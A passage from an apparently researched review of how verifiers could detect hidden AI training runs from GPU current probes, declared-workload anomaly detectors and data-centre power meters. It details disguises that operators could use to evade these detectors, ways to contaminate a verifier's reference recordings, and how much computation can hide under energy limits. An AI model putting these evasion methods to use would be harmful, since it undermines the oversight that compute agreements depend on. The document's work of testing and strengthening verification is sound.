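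The coil has to go around the wires that feed one GPU, so someone has to open the server. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, along with rules and tamper-resistant equipment to protect the probe's output. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers have yet to develop. They also want both sides to vet the sensors extensively, since a verifier could use them to spy. Even an honestly installed coil can miss some of the current. In these experiments, it surrounded the GPU's auxiliary power cable and missed whatever current the chip drew through its motherboard slot.

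Rahman, who co-wrote the telemetry study, also plans to repeat its classification work with external sensors. He explains the plan in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project description on the research funding site Manifund.

### Hiding training from a detector that looks for it

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long. Of these, 680 cover 17 families of openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each family was recorded ten times doing inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. The researchers started the program afresh for every recording so that traces of earlier work on the chip could not help the detector.

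Like the telemetry classifier, this classifier uses one random forest to pick out AI work and a second to recognise training. It was 97% accurate on model families absent from its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%, since 510 of the 930 recordings show training. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.955 out of 1. This measure accounts for both missed cases and false ones, and weights the three types of work equally so that the largest doesn't dominate.

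The weight update is the clearest sign of training. During the forward and backward passes, the chip is busy with arithmetic. Memory speed then limits the chip while it updates the weights, and the current briefly becomes quieter, which doesn't happen during inference.

Four classes of disguise, each run ten times on each of the 17 model families, produced another 680 recordings. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector caught in three settings, which differ in what the detector had learned from: ordinary work only, ordinary work plus the three classes of disguise not under test, or all four classes but not the model family under test.

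| Class of disguise | Ordinary work only | Disguise unseen | Model unseen | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update broken up | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Small partial updates mixed with much inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

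The hardest class also did best against telemetry, where detection fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's higher speed makes such disguises substantially more difficult, and note that it needs only five seconds of data. But the comparison favours the probe, because the telemetry attackers used the internals of a particular classifier to design their version, while the version tested on the probe followed a fixed recipe.

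The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 families, so they do not show the best and worst families. With only 17 families and an average of about 70%, an interval as wide as 48–88% means that the detector must have caught almost every recording of some models and very few of others. An operator with its own copy of the detector could test beforehand which group its model belonged to. Detection was much better when the detector had seen the disguise on other models, so an unfamiliar disguise hindered it more than an unfamiliar model did.

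### What an added rule is worth

The forest misses the hardest disguise because it summarises the whole recording, and the weight update takes up only about 1% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single brief dip:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

Current here means the root-mean-square current over half-millisecond frames. Forward and backward passes draw fairly level current, so their depth is near zero, while the disguised recordings had a median depth of about 0.68. The rule changes the forest's label from inference to training when the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the dip's power lies below 10 kilohertz. The frequency condition excludes dips caused by an idle chip. With the rule, the detector caught at least 98% of recordings with the hardest disguise, even when the forest had no examples of it.

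The two researchers set the threshold using only ordinary recordings, a sensible precaution against fitting the rule to the disguise. But they decided to look for a dip after seeing which disguise got through, so that disguise influenced the detector's design even though the forest was not trained on it. The 98% is good evidence that the detector now resists a known attack, but the 48–88% from before the repair is a better guide to how it would do against the next one.

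Still, the rule may apply more broadly than an ordinary patch, because it targets the weight update, which every kind of training needs, rather than a quirk of the disguise. If the update necessarily caused a brief quiet dip, an operator could not hide the dip without giving up training. But the experiments show only that the dip occurs with the researchers' software and settings, which an operator could change. Nobody has attacked the rule since the researchers added it. They also did not test combinations of different classes of disguise, as the telemetry study did in its fourth round.

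*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that imitating permitted work is much harder for an operator who does not know the details of the check and cannot risk being caught. Rival states would probably insist on seeing those details, so a forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, suggests publishing the method and keeping secret only when the verifier measures and which samples it chooses. This secrecy makes rehearsing a disguise less reliable when the verifier checks only part of the time, but it helps little against a disguise that works at every moment.

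A rule developed later can also catch earlier cheating. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that verifiers update their classifier periodically and run it again over stored logs. If they keep the recordings of the GPU's current, an updated classifier may detect a disguise that works today, so an operator that fears later exposure has to consider rules that do not exist yet. How well this deters cheating depends on whether verifiers store the recordings and on what consequences the operator faces if it is caught after the model is finished.

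New rules also raise false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule caused no false alarms on the recordings used to set it. When they tested it on held-back ordinary recordings, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the detector. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each judged once an hour, an extra 2.5 points means 250 more false flags every hour. A verifier that added a rule for each new disguise would see such an increase repeatedly.

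### The price of a disguise

Every disguise slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on four of the 17 models, where disguised training processed 28% to 69% less text per second than openly training the whole model. An operator with a fixed deadline would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips.

The disguise that slowed training most was not always the hardest to catch. On the largest of the four models, the hardest class to catch reduced training speed by 34%. Deliberately slowing the training reduced speed by more, yet the hardened detector always caught it. The 34% figure understates the hardest class's disadvantage for two reasons. This disguise updates only a small fraction of the model's parameters, so the model learns less flexibly from each unit of text than it would in full training. Undisguised partial updates are also faster than full training, so the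 loss would be larger if measured against them.

In the experiments, the inference mixed into the training was a decoy, but a company could use its customers' paid requests instead, so hiding the training would waste less computing power than the experiments suggest. The forum post argues that losing computing power deters people who want a profit, but not those preparing for catastrophic misuse, who may accept the loss and wait. For them, it would rely on other measures, such as registers of chips and checks on their location.

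### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A detector that looks for training has to learn from examples of training, and it benefits from examples of every disguise the verifier can think of. Scher and Thiergart had proposed a different check, in which the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's hardware, records the signature of each permitted workload, and later flags activity that matches none of them. A disguise then has to resemble the declared work, which is harder than not resembling training. Baker and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the verifier records the signatures on its own chips, so those signatures would have to match the same workloads on the operator's chips.

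Kimpson found no earlier experiment on this idea with sensors outside the chip, and tested it with 62 runs and 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference, which put quite different loads on the chip. In the first phase (called prompt processing here), the model reads the whole request at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory speed is the limit.

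The detector is a one-class model, built from examples of permitted work alone. Its method, an isolation forest, splits the examples at random values of randomly chosen features until each one stands by itself. An unusual example takes few splits to separate, while one in a dense group takes many. The standard score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x) ÷ c)

where h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate recording x over all the trees, 500 in this case, and c is the average to be expected for a sample of that size. A score closer to 1 means that the recording is less like the declared work.

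Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features for each. Kimpson trained the forest on 680 windows of token generation, prompt processing and idling, then used a separate set of 340 windows, half generation and half idling, to set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of them exceeded. These two sets make up the reference.

When the detector runs as a continuous monitor, a new window starts every second and overlaps the previous one. The detector starts an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows, and ends the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row.

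### The detection results and their exposure

The disguises fell into five classes: alternating training with inference, running both side by side, making the timing irregular, padding the work, and limiting the chip's power. The detector flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9% of the windows in each other class, without having seen any of them. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of token generation and 0.1% of idling.

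That day also contained 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Kimpson left out four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught only where the detector had rarely flagged the gaps between episodes, so that a constant alarm would not count as a catch. The monitor also caught all 188 under stricter and looser alarm rules, and with thresholds that flagged between 1% and 10% of the threshold set.

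These results look much better than 48–88%, but the tests differed. Kimpson's recordings do not include the disguise that was hardest to detect both with telemetry and in the earlier probe study. All 188 episodes belonged to a single class, in which training and inference alternate. The side-by-side results came from only three runs, made while the detector was being developed and not on the separate test day. Nobody adjusted a disguise after seeing how the detector responded.

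The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during idling, which took up 8.35 of those hours. That corresponds to roughly 1,200 false alarms an hour on 10,000 idle chips, though an estimate from one event is unreliable. The test day included only 0.475 hours of token generation and no prompt processing. No false alarms occurred during token generation, but the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour at the 95% confidence level, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. To show that the rate is below one per chip per month, a tester would need about 2,160 hours of token generation without an alarm.

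An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did work unlike its declaration, which need not be training. On undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so an alarm does not prove that any model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. The approach suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare all its work. It would produce constant alarms at a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

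### Loud and silent failure

The check can go wrong when the reference does not match the declared work. Kimpson calls a failure loud if it causes alarms on declared work, because the verifier can then see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. The table shows how small the difference between a loud and a silent failure can be.

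| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Side-by-side training flagged | Hidden episodes | Behaviour on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompts, idling | Generation, idling | 100% | All 188 caught | One false alarm | None |
| Generation | Generation | 100% | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idling | Loud |
| Generation | Generation, idling | 0% | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

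In the loud case, inspectors forget to record idling. The forest gives an idle chip a high anomaly score, so the alarm stays on. This makes the monitor useless but the mistake obvious. In the silent case, they include idling when setting the threshold but not when building the forest. Idle windows therefore get high scores, which raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below the new threshold and passes. The higher threshold also suppresses the alarms that would have shown that prompt processing is missing from the forest too.

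An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson simulated this by adding windows of undisguised training to each part of the reference. The threshold was the more sensitive part. It is set at the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so training only has to make up about 5% of the set to raise it. Adding 18 windows to the 340, or a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings, cut detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero and, if anything, made false alarms rarer.

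Contaminating the forest took more examples of training, and the number depended on the kind of training. When open training of the whole model made up 7% of the examples, the forest flagged none of another run of the same kind, but it still flagged every window of training with partial updates. For the best-hidden run, median detection fell to zero only when training made up 60% of the examples.

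The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does during the recording. Kimpson calls for witnessed sessions in which the operator cannot train, but the study took its own reference from honest runs and did not test a way of witnessing them. Nuclear warhead verification has a similar problem. Inspectors may compare each item with a template, and the hard part is showing that the template is a real warhead. Here the verifier has to know what a chip is doing before it has a working instrument to detect it. Other methods, such as rerunning the declared work on a trusted machine, might establish this more easily for a short session than for months of operation.

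### Control tests

A monitor can be quiet because it has failed, so the verifier needs to deliberately run some training on the chip and see whether the alarm goes off. This control test exposes the silent failure in the table, because the working monitor flagged 100% of open training and the failed one flagged 0.17%.

The same control would not reveal a slightly contaminated threshold. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of open training but missed the best-hidden run completely. Open training scores much higher than hidden training, so it stays above a slightly raised threshold. To detect this kind of contamination, a control has to resemble the permitted work as closely as hidden training does.

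This reduces the method's main advantage somewhat. The verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training, but needs some to test it. It can only test disguises it has thought of, and a stronger one might lie closer to the declared work than any of its controls. Some advantage remains, because a disguise the verifier hasn't thought of leaves a gap in the audit but doesn't change what the detector flags.

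Even with a clean reference, the lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. The threshold was also uncertain, because it came from one short run of token generation and one of idling. Kimpson resampled these runs to estimate the uncertainty and got thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641, the highest of which is only 0.017 below that score. The idle recordings, which largely determined the threshold, were less stable than the others. They may also have consisted mostly of electrical noise at frequencies too high for the equipment to sample properly, so another recording device could produce a different threshold.

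References can also go out of date. When the reference covered several days, token generation looked much the same over the five days of recording. In a rougher check, Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single run. With these, the detector flagged 29% of token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A verifier would therefore have to return for several recording sessions. It would also need to record every kind of declared work, because the detector flagged 100% of prompt processing when the reference left it out. An operator that serves many models under varying demand would have far more to declare. Nobody has tested how the amount of recording grows with the declaration, or whether permitting more signatures makes it easier for disguised work to resemble one of them.

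### Detectors on unfamiliar work

Kimpson also tried the earlier study's detectors on the new recordings. One had learned from ordinary work only, and the other, the hardened version, from disguised training as well. Both recognised all the open training, and neither flagged any token generation. They disagreed on the rest:

| Recordings flagged as training | Ordinary-work detector | Hardened detector |
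|---|---|---|
| Declared prompt processing | 2.4% | 100% |
| Side-by-side training, 25% target share | 100% | 100% |
| Side-by-side training, 50% target share | 0% | 100% |
| Side-by-side training, 75% target share | 100% | 100% |

The hardened detector caught every hidden run, but it would also have raised a false alarm whenever an honest operator's model processed a prompt. The other detector largely avoided these false alarms but missed one hidden run entirely. Without labelled recordings from the site, a verifier could not have known which fault to expect. The hardened detector's overall false-alarm rate on declared inference would not have revealed its failure on prompt processing. That rate was only 16.7%, because the recordings contained five times as much token generation as prompt processing.

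Hardening probably caused the false alarms. Some of the disguised recordings are labeled as training even though nearly all their activity is inference. A forest trained on them may flag certain patterns of real inference. That would be a hidden drawback of adding disguises to the training data, which both the telemetry study and Gargiulo and Kulp present mainly as an improvement.

Kimpson refitted the two forests from the published recordings and method, using a lower sampling rate and 25 features instead of 30. The rebuilt version was 90.8% accurate on the earlier study's data, compared with the 97% Gargiulo and Kulp reported, so the original detectors might have done better on the new recordings.

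A further test makes it unlikely that the rebuilding explains everything. Kimpson followed the earlier study's design to make 300 new recordings on the monitored GPU, and trained a classifier on them. It caught only 0.6% of the best-hidden run and flagged all the prompt processing from the development recordings. The chip and probe were the same, so the likely cause is a difference in the workloads or between recording sessions. Rahman and Tajdari had found that their classifier worked well on GPU models absent from its training data, but that test used a single collection of workloads. It may be harder to make a classifier work on another operator's programs than on a new GPU model.

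The classifier did far better when its training data included the declared work on the monitored chip. It then detected all the side-by-side training and all 188 episodes, but only 76% of the weakest run with irregular timing. A version whose training data included open training but no disguised training still detected 100% of the best-hidden run, but its false-alarm rate on token generation was 5.3%, compared with 0.6% for the one-class model. Much of the benefit of the declared-work check therefore seems to come from recording the permitted work on the monitored chip, and less from using a one-class model.

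### One chip and small models

Neither study shows how a probe would perform on the training runs that an agreement would cover. Both recorded a single GPU of one type. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest model had 21 billion parameters, and Kimpson's only model had 168 million, small enough to train on one chip. Larger runs exchange data between chips, which may make training easier to recognise or may change the rhythm that the detectors learned.

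The attacks were limited too. Gargiulo and Kulp call their four disguises initial insights, not a comprehensive test. Kimpson says that no attacker adapted to the detector, and assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed the check, had in mind a well-resourced state that could run any code to imitate permitted activity. The groups that ran the two tests have released their recordings, so others can try stronger disguises against the same data.

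Neither study tried one probe on several GPUs at once. A meter on a building's power supply would remove the need to open every server, but it would record the combined power draw of thousands of chips.

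## Detecting training from a data centre's power draw

A power meter for a whole building or a rack of servers may take only about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as the current probe. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues examined whether such a meter could still reveal a large training run hidden in a workload declared as inference, and what an operator would lose by hiding it. In their simulations, the meter usually could, if the chips trained in step with one another.

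### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its share, then all the chips exchange gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can start the next batch until the exchange is complete. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a production run of this kind. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, were concerned about damage to the power grid. A chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the swings can reach tens of megawatts at one site. Most of the variation in the readings was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

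Machines running inference do not fluctuate in sync, because serving software adds and removes requests at every step. Their power swings therefore partly cancel. The total swing of N chips working in sync grows in proportion to N, while that of N independent machines grows only as √N, so training is easier to detect at larger scale. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, partly because there were no other chips to exchange gradients with.

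The rhythm of training steps also drifts, because each step lasts as long as its slowest chip takes. One overheating chip or congested network link therefore delays the whole run. Such faults can cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A run that completes one step per second may later complete 0.9 or 0.8 steps per second.

### The signal and the test

The simulated meter records the sum of three parts:

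P(t) = P₀ + P_main(t) + P_background(t)

P₀ is the site's constant overhead. The background consists of four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (further training of existing models), which together account for a tenth of the peak computing power. The verifier has to choose between two hypotheses about the main job:

H₀: the main job is the declared inference  
H₁: the main job is a training run

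Under H₁, the main job's power alternates between about 100% of its peak during computation and 70% during the exchange. The duration of step i is

Tᵢ = 1 ÷ [f₀ gᵢ (1 + ξᵢ)]

where f₀ is the run's basic rhythm, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second. The term ξᵢ is a small random change, drawn afresh at each step. It blurs the rhythm without moving its average. The term gᵢ is the drift, which carries over from one step to the next and so does move it.

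Ko and Zhu (2025) developed the training part of this model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study the grid. Kimpson and colleagues added the drift and the inference part. In their model, inference power draw varies more strongly than training power draw at the relevant frequencies, but its variation is spread over a wide band.

A fixed-frequency test averages the power spectrum over the recording and looks for a sharp peak. If the rhythm drifts, its energy spreads over many frequencies and the peak disappears. The Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, instead looks for a peak that moves slowly.

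The tracker takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures the power in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The brightness of bin k in frame j is

L(k, j) = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power across the band in that frame)

The tracker then chooses one bin per frame so that the path through them scores as highly as possible. Its score is

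V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

The second sum subtracts one point for every bin the path moves between frames. Suppose the rhythm has just risen by one bin, and the old bin now has a brightness of 0.2 and the new one 2.5. Moving to the new bin adds 1.5 after the penalty, and staying adds only 0.2, so the path moves. Random noise also has bright spots, but they jump around, so the penalties would cancel the brightness gained by following them.

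There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, because for each bin in the current frame it needs to keep only the best path ending there. It extends those 23 paths to the next frame, again keeps the best one for each bin, and repeats this to the end. The verifier declares training when V exceeds a threshold v, which Kimpson and colleagues set from simulated innocent recordings so that

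Pr(V > v | H₀) = 1%

### Detection without concealment

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected all 200 simulated training runs at each drift level up to 0.4 cycles a second. Its lowest detection rate was 96%, at the most extreme level, 1.5. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was constant, 59% with a drift of 0.1 and 23% with a drift of 0.4. An ordinary fault could cause a drift of 0.1, so the fixed-frequency test would miss many runs by operators who weren't trying to evade it.

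The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on few recordings. For each comparison, Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than two of 200 innocent recordings exceeded it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

The meter can be modest, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, a rhythm that repeats once a second cancels out, and detection falls to 32%. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

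One meter also produces far fewer decisions than a separate sensor on every chip. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false flags a day for the whole site. However, a flag does not show which chips to inspect.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

The simulated operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, and controls everything behind the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, one at a time, at 46 settings in all. For each disguise, the table shows the largest share of five-minute windows hidden at any setting, and the extra training time at that setting. The last row shows a stronger form of varied work that they added afterwards.

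| Class of disguise | Hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Hidden from the tracker | Extra time per unit of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | 88% | 24% | 159% |
| Deliberate drift | 71% | 3% or less | 356% |
| Varied work per step | 88% | 55% | about 0% |
| Five others: shifted step boundaries, a moved rhythm, softened transitions, filled-in pauses, dilution | a large share, except for softened transitions | 0% | mostly not measured |
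| Varied work, stronger form | not reported | 73% | none expected |

The tracker detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of the 46 settings. Irregular pauses prevent detection only when they are long, and the chips do no useful work during a pause. Varying the work avoids losing that time because the chips stay busy.

The result for dilution is weaker than it looks. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the power, they gave the difference to small training and fine-tuning runs in the background, whose power draw has its own rhythms. In a separate test without that background, three classifiers detected every run when unrelated work made up the other half of the load. Neither test hid a small amount of training in a large amount of inference, which was the hardest case to detect with both chip telemetry and the current probe.

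A better statistic helps only a little. The tracker scores the single best path, whereas the optimal test under the same assumptions adds up the evidence from every path. In a new set of simulations, the optimal test detected the strongest disguise in 36% of windows, compared with 28% for the tracker.

### The price in computing power

Varied work costs the operator learning instead of time. At each training step, the chips average the gradient over a batch of data. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but with diminishing returns. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, a step on a batch of size B makes a fraction

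h(B) = B ÷ (B + B_noise)

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which a step makes half that progress. An operator who varies the batch widely puts much of its data into oversized batches, where each piece of text adds little.

To measure the loss, the three researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text, with and without the disguise. They then found the point at which honest training had reached the same loss:

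learning cost = (tokens used with the disguise ÷ tokens honest training needs) − 1

One disguise hid 73% of windows with an overhead of 93%, and another hid 55% with an overhead of 267%. The range of 93% to 267% therefore covers two different disguises and is not a margin of error around one estimate. An operator would have no reason to choose the second, since the first hid more with less overhead. After the researchers tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs, the first disguise's overhead was 81%.

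If the ratios held at scale, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train openly would take 1.93 × 10²⁵ with the more efficient disguise and 3.67 × 10²⁵ with the other. On the same chips, a 100-day run would last at least 193 days, giving the verifier more time to detect it.

The ratios may not hold, because the overhead depends on how the operator's normal batch compares with the noise scale. In the experiment, the honest batch was 8 units and the noise scale was about 14. For the disguise with the higher overhead, the formula predicts an overhead of 184% if the noise scale is 8, but only 53% if it is 128. The overhead would therefore be lower for an operator whose normal batches are small relative to the noise scale.

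The formula also fits the measurements poorly. It predicted an overhead of 163% for the disguise that measured 267%, and about 25% for the one that measured 93%. It assumes that the operator retunes the learning rate (the size of each weight change) for every batch, so a skilled team might recover some of the difference. This would not be trivial, since the researchers' attempt to adjust the learning rate from step to step raised the overhead to 116%. But they tried only a few schedules on one small model, and an operator planning a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars could search much more thoroughly.

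### From five minutes to a day

The strongest disguise hides training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but within a day the verifier still catches 87% of the runs that use it, because flags add up over the day's 288 windows. Innocent work triggers about three flags a day. A training run that the tracker catches in 27% of windows would trigger about 78, far too many to be chance.

Counting flags works only if the verifier decides in advance how long to count. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a test that can stop at any time. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that scored at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier:

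e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The verifier multiplies these values together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical innocent window has p near 0.5 and shrinks the product by about 30%. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five, and two windows that score higher than all 5,000 innocent ones are enough for an alarm. During innocent work e averages 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms.

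The test caught every run with the weaker disguise within six hours. With the stronger one, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. The other 13% went undetected because the 27% chance of detection in each window is an average over very different runs. If every run had that chance, the test should have caught them all within the day. When the rhythm was between about 0.9 and 1.3 steps a second, the tracker caught only 1% to 7% of windows, at worst no better than its false-alarm rate. Each run kept the same rhythm all day, so a run that was hard to detect stayed hard to detect. For 25 of the 200 runs, the multipliers did not grow on average, and this test would not catch them however long it ran.

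The 87% also depends on how Kimpson and colleagues chose the rhythm, which they drew at random from 0.5 to 1.5. In practice, the rhythm depends on the model size, the batch size and how the work is divided among chips, and the operator has some control over all of these. The hard range covers about 40% of the rhythms they drew. If all the undetected runs were in that range, as its low detection rates suggest, an operator who stayed within it would go undetected for a day about a third of the time. A real run might drift out of the hard range over several months, but the study did not simulate that.

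### Innocent loads and unsynchronised training

The tracker detects a periodic schedule, which need not come from training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five other loads with similar cycles: a full training step whose result the chips discard, gradient calculations without weight updates, a repeating program unrelated to AI, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. The verifier's three classifiers used the tracker's score or other features of the power trace. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

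A better classifier could not fix this entirely. A run that discards its updates draws power on the same schedule as a real training run, so any method that uses only power readings will flag both equally often. An operator who is hiding training has no reason to run such a decoy, but the other loads could occur at an honest site. A real A100 produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever its load varied. Inference can also be periodic, for example when a company runs a large batch of evaluations in sync across many chips.

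The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the modelled inference workloads, and an honest company whose workload repeats at regular intervals might trigger an alarm in almost every window. Gravitational-wave observatories list the frequencies that their own equipment produces and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could do the same for each site, but an operator who knew the list could hide training by shifting its rhythm to a listed frequency.

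The opposite problem is asynchronous training, in which chips do not all wait for one another before continuing, so their power swings need not line up. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods have drawbacks for accuracy and reliable convergence, but an operator might accept those drawbacks to avoid detection. The only test of this kind used a simulated run with large drifts and slips in timing. One classifier detected it every time, and the other two detected it 47% and 59% of the time.

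An operator could also slow the rhythm until its frequency falls below the band the verifier searches. This requires larger batches, which eventually waste data. The verifier could respond by searching lower frequencies over longer frames.

### Smoothed power and simulated traces

Data centres already have an innocent reason to smooth out the power swings that training produces, because grid operators may limit how fast a site's demand can change and how much it can oscillate at particular frequencies. Choukse and colleagues tested three ways to do this: filler computation during the pauses, limits built into the chip's firmware, and energy storage in the racks. Their filler software could hold a chip at its full rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. Crawford, Hunyh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Center Duty Cycle Development*, also propose rack-level storage. They report that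 a rack of AI chips can now draw more than 600 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 40 kilowatts before the growth of AI.

An operator could use such equipment to hide training with much less than 93% more computation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated filled-in pauses, and the tracker still caught every run. The small training runs in the background may have made detection easier, though, because their rhythms stand out more when the main job is steady. The researchers did not test the tracker on output from a real smoothing system, and they left out storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which they accept would erase the signal at the meter.

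A verifier could respond by placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs access to the racks and loses much of the benefit of measuring at the edge of the building.

All the detection rates come from simulated power traces. Ko and Zhu took their parameters from published measurements, but could check the traces only qualitatively because companies keep site-level readings private. The model may understate the training signal, because its power falls by about 30% while chips exchange gradients, whereas Choukse and colleagues found that a chip's power could fall almost to idle. The simulated inference traces, which affect the false-alarm rate, have weaker support because nobody has compared them with measured traces.

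*Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads* presents an open dataset of real training sessions on one or more servers, recorded at intervals of less than a second. These recordings could be used to test whether the modelled rhythm and drift are realistic. They cannot show what ordinary inference looks like at the scale of a building, and Kimpson and colleagues say they do not yet have the equipment for a large measured test.

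### How much hidden computation a meter can exclude

Some agreements would allow small training runs and prohibit large ones. The tracker would find the permitted runs too, and their rhythm does not show how much computation they do. A verifier might try to work that out from the total energy used. But as Kimpson and colleagues found in their companion paper on hidden computation, a meter on its own cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the period at the declared number format. Two limits produce this figure, one from energy and one from capacity. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies. For an A100 whose declared work uses a common 16-bit format, their measurements give approximately

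energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26  
capacity limit = 2(1 − h)

and the smaller of the two applies. In the energy limit, 2.14 is the spread in the cost of a declared operation (1.10 to 2.19 picojoules) divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one (0.51). The 0.26 comes from 41 watts of uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else. The 2 in the capacity limit allows for a hidden format that runs twice as fast. The lines cross at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16.

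To see how much of this an operator could use, the researchers ran pairs of ten-second tests that drew almost the same energy. One test did only the declared work, in a form that used more energy than necessary. The other did the same work more efficiently and used the energy saved for hidden operations. When the declared work took up about 22% of the chip's capacity, the hidden work took up another 41%, and the energy reading stayed within the range for honest work.

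The verifier can lower the limit by learning more or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it, and from the third row onwards the verifier can also observe the chip's clock speed and memory use. The last column converts the limit into days of full-speed work that could be hidden on one chip in a 30-day month.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work | Days per month |
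|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 35 |
| Rerun of the declared work, clock speed unknown | about 1 | 30 |
| Rerun, with clock speed and memory use observed | 0.34 | 10 |
| Hidden work costs as much as measured neural-network layers | 0.071 | 2 |
| Chip never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 2 |

Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware shows how much energy it should have needed, so the operator can no longer run it using little energy and claim that it used a lot. But the energy also depends on the chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed, the energy per operation could still differ by a factor of about 1.5, and rerunning the work achieves almost nothing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the speed, though they consider none of them ready for use: signed readings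 from the chip, a site rule that fixes the speed, or an antenna beside the rack.

The limit of 0.34 also holds only if the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. Four A100s matched to within 2% to 3%, but the larger mismatch that the researchers suggest for chips from different makers would raise the limit to about 0.54.

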